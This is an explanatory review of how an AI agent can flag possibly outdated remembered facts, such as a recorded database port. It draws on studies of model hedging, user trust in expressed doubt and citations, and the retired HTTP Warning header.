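$$\frac{\Pr(\text{stale} \mid \text{flag})}{\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{stale})}{\Pr(\text{true})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{stale})}{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{true})}$$

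For the selective agent, the odds that a flagged fact is stale are $\frac{20}{80} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2$, or two stale facts for every true one. If the agent flags everything, both flag rates are 1 and the odds stay at $\frac{20}{80}$.

An agent that flags everything makes 0 confident errors but flags 100% of true facts, while the selective policy makes 4 errors and flags 10% of true facts. A developer who reports only the number of confident errors will therefore make the worst flagging policy look like the best. The developer also needs to report the share of true facts that the agent flagged.

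The 67% also depends on the share of facts that were stale. If only 20 facts in 1,000 were stale, an agent with the same two rates would flag 16 stale facts and 98 true ones, so only 14% of its flags would be correct.

Flagging every recalled fact is useful when an answer also contains facts that the agent has just looked up, because the flags let the reader tell the two groups apart. The flags don't show which recalled facts are more likely to be out of date.

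### Whether models express doubt about the right claims

To flag selectively, an agent must know which claims to doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, do this without being told to. They asked 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that omitted its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

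The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so doubtful wording is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one has the more doubtful wording 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

An agent with these rates would flag about 5 of the 20 stale facts in the earlier example and 9 of the 80 true ones. It would state the other 15 stale facts confidently.

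The incomplete questions resemble a stale memory in that the prompt lacks a fact the answer depends on. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Of the answers they gave, 52.0% were wrong, but only 5.7% mentioned the missing information or the model's assumption about it. The models did not hedge wrong answers to incomplete questions significantly more often than wrong answers to complete ones. The exact rates should be read with some caution, because the models ran with little or no reasoning and the two raters at first agreed poorly on what counted as a hedge.

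Telling models to express uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) instructed 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to add a phrase such as "I think" when they were unsure. They measured each model's confidence in a sentence by repeating the question several times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. Each model could use uncertainty phrases in its own way, even "perhaps" for near certainty, as long as it did so consistently.

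Even by this lenient standard, the phrases conveyed little. Confidence in individual answers ranged from 0 to 1, but the average confidence behind each phrase was similar. The phrases also changed meaning from one subject to another. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase differed from the confidence behind individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets.

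Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader may learn something from the presence of a hedge, but little from whether it is "probably" or "I think".

Training can make a model's wording match its confidence more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that adds a hedge to each assertion to match the model's confidence in it, leaves the assertion itself unchanged, and trains the model on the result. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), in its review of earlier work, says this made the hedges fit better. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports improvements of up to 61% from a method that needs no retraining. It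 also found that methods designed to match a model's confidence to the facts tended to make its wording reflect its own uncertainty less accurately.

But these methods have the wrong goal for stale memories. They match the model's wording to its own confidence, and a model that has "Staging database: port 5433" in its context will probably answer "5433" every time someone asks for the port. Its confidence would be close to 1 by the measure that Liu and Cohan used, so a model trained perfectly with these methods would state the old port without a hedge.

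Ordinary code can supply some of the reasons to doubt the port. It could look up a memory's date and source, check the session log, and attach a standard flag to the claim if the agent never opened the source. But this would flag every unchecked memory unless the code could also estimate which facts are likely to have changed.

### How people respond to expressed doubt

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether readers rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's".

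*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people in the United States on whether an AI's expressions of doubt help people reach the right answer. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot answers. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

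| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Doubt in the first person | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Doubt in general terms | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. People who saw the general wording also agreed less and answered correctly more often, but their differences from the first group could be due to chance. People without any AI answers did best, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

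Randomly placed doubt improved accuracy even though, in the terms of the worked example, these flags had a ratio of 1. People trusted the system too much, so anything that lowered their reliance on it was likely to help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without any expressed doubt were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who never saw its answers.

This benefit might not carry over to a memory store in which most facts are still true. Kim and colleagues also compared answers with and without doubt within the same groups:

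| Wording of the doubt | AI answer | Correct without doubt | Correct with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| First person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| General | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| General | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |

With the first-person wording, doubt added 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and cost 3.0 points when it was right. If $q$ is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, doubt helps on balance when

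$$8.4q > 3.0(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above about 26%. For the general wording, the threshold is about 43%. In the example of 100 memories, flagging everything gives $q = 20\%$, below both thresholds, and selective flagging gives 67%, above both.

These thresholds are rough because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis with eight questions, and because a comparison with the group that saw no expressions of doubt found no loss of accuracy when the AI was right. Still, by this arithmetic, a flag that works well in a test with many errors could be useless or harmful in an accurate memory system.

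Selective flags might also make readers trust the unflagged facts too much, including the four that are stale. The experiment gives little sign of this. When an answer was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the general-wording group were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt, and people in the first-person group did better. But eight questions may be too few for people to start treating the absence of a warning as a guarantee.

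Expressing doubt in the first person also led people to consult other sources more often. They reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of those that did not. They did not click the AI's own links significantly more often.

Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the system expressed doubt, and 102 thought it had trouble with that particular question. A few thought the company wanted to avoid liability or make the system seem thoughtful. A staleness flag includes the reason for the doubt, so readers should have less need to guess, though the study did not test such wording.

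### Trust in citations that few people open

A memory citation may have the opposite effect on readers from a staleness flag. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations that the researchers took at random from earlier participants' questions.

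Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers with citations, and more than half of the participants never did. When people had looked at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations (the difference could be due to chance). Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust mainly among people who didn't look at them.

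People who checked also gave lower ratings in general. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that distrust leads people to check, but a disappointing citation could also lower trust, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

Other studies also find that few people open citations. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above the results, people clicked one of its first three cited sources in about 1% of visits. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students had good reason to look at the references but seldom did, and their satisfaction remained high. *Understanding Usage and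 Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) covers the users of Asta, a tool for finding and summarising research papers.

| Source | Who could check | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | People searching Google | Clicking one of the first three cited sources | About 1% of visits with an AI summary |
| *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* | Users of a research tool | Clicking a link | At least 15% of paper-search reports; average click rates of 3.8% to 5.5% for question-answering reports |
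| Ding and colleagues | Paid participants with their own questions | Hovering to see the address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Students judging accuracy | Clicking a reference | About 12% with ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
| Kim and colleagues | Paid participants with difficult medical questions | Clicking at least one link | 31% to 35% of answers |

The rates are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Many Google searches need no check, and the 1% leaves out sources that appear only after a further click. But even people asked to find the right answer left most citations unopened. A developer might open the notes for their own project more often, but none of these studies tested memory entries.

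Citing the note of 3 March may make the user trust port 5433 more, even though few users will open the note. So the agent has to put the information that matters in the answer itself, for example by writing "recorded on 3 March, not checked today" next to the port, where a user who never opens the citation can still read it.

Expressions of doubt and citations might work better together. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park combined them in a small 2025 pilot. Participants checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. When they checked, they accepted 58% of answers whose source supported them and 16% of answers whose source was unrelated. With only six participants, the study can at most suggest that a flag leads people to open citations.

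It also hints at a risk for stale memories. People accepted answers more readily when the source matched the answer, and a stale note matches the outdated answer drawn from it. If a flag leads the user to open only the note, they may trust the wrong port again.

### The HTTP warning for stale pages

The web once had a standard staleness flag. A browser, or a server between the browser and a website, can save time by keeping a copy of a page and reusing it later. A store of these copies is called a cache, and a copy can become outdated, just as a memory entry can. HTTP, the rules by which browsers and websites exchange pages, let a cache attach a line called "Warning" to what it sent. The line held a numeric code, the name of the software that added it, a short text and sometimes a date, according to the reference site http.dev.

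The IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Warn Codes* (2014), the official register, lists the codes. Three of them have close counterparts in an agent's answer:

| Code | Text | Counterpart for the staging port |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Response is Stale | "This comes from an old note" |
| 111 | Revalidation Failed | "I tried to open the configuration file and couldn't" |
| 113 | Heuristic Expiration | "I am guessing how long this note stays good" |

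In HTTP, a cached copy is "stale" once it has outlived the period for which the cache may treat it as fresh. The page itself may not have changed, and IETF's *HTTP Caching* (2022), the current standard, makes the same point about expiry dates. Code 110 was therefore a warning about age, like the notice in Claude Code. The cache removed codes of this type once it had successfully checked the copy with the website, just as an agent should drop its flag after reading the configuration file.

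The 2022 standard, also known as RFC 9111, made the Warning line obsolete. It gives these reasons:

- Caches and other intermediate software did not add the line in practice.
- Programs seldom showed it to users.
- Much of its content was available elsewhere in the response, for example in a field that gives the copy's age. Nottingham had already pointed out this duplication for codes 110 and 113 in 2011, while the standard was under revision.
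- The rest was potentially useful but "entirely advisory", meaning that no program had to act on it.

The first two reasons could also apply to agents. An earlier draft of the standard said that caches should add code 110 to stale responses, but they did not. A model could similarly fail to follow a prompt to flag old memories, and an age notice could reach the model but never the user.

The duplication matters less for agents. A browser could work out a copy's age from other fields, but if an agent answers "The staging database uses port 5433" without a date, the user has to open the memory entry to find out how old the information is.

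HTTP lets a website forbid caches from reusing a stale copy of a page until they have checked with the site. The IETF reserves this rule for cases where skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. If the cache can't reach the site, it should return an error instead of the old copy. Likewise, an agent should check that port 5433 is still correct before deleting data through it, and should report an error if it can't check.
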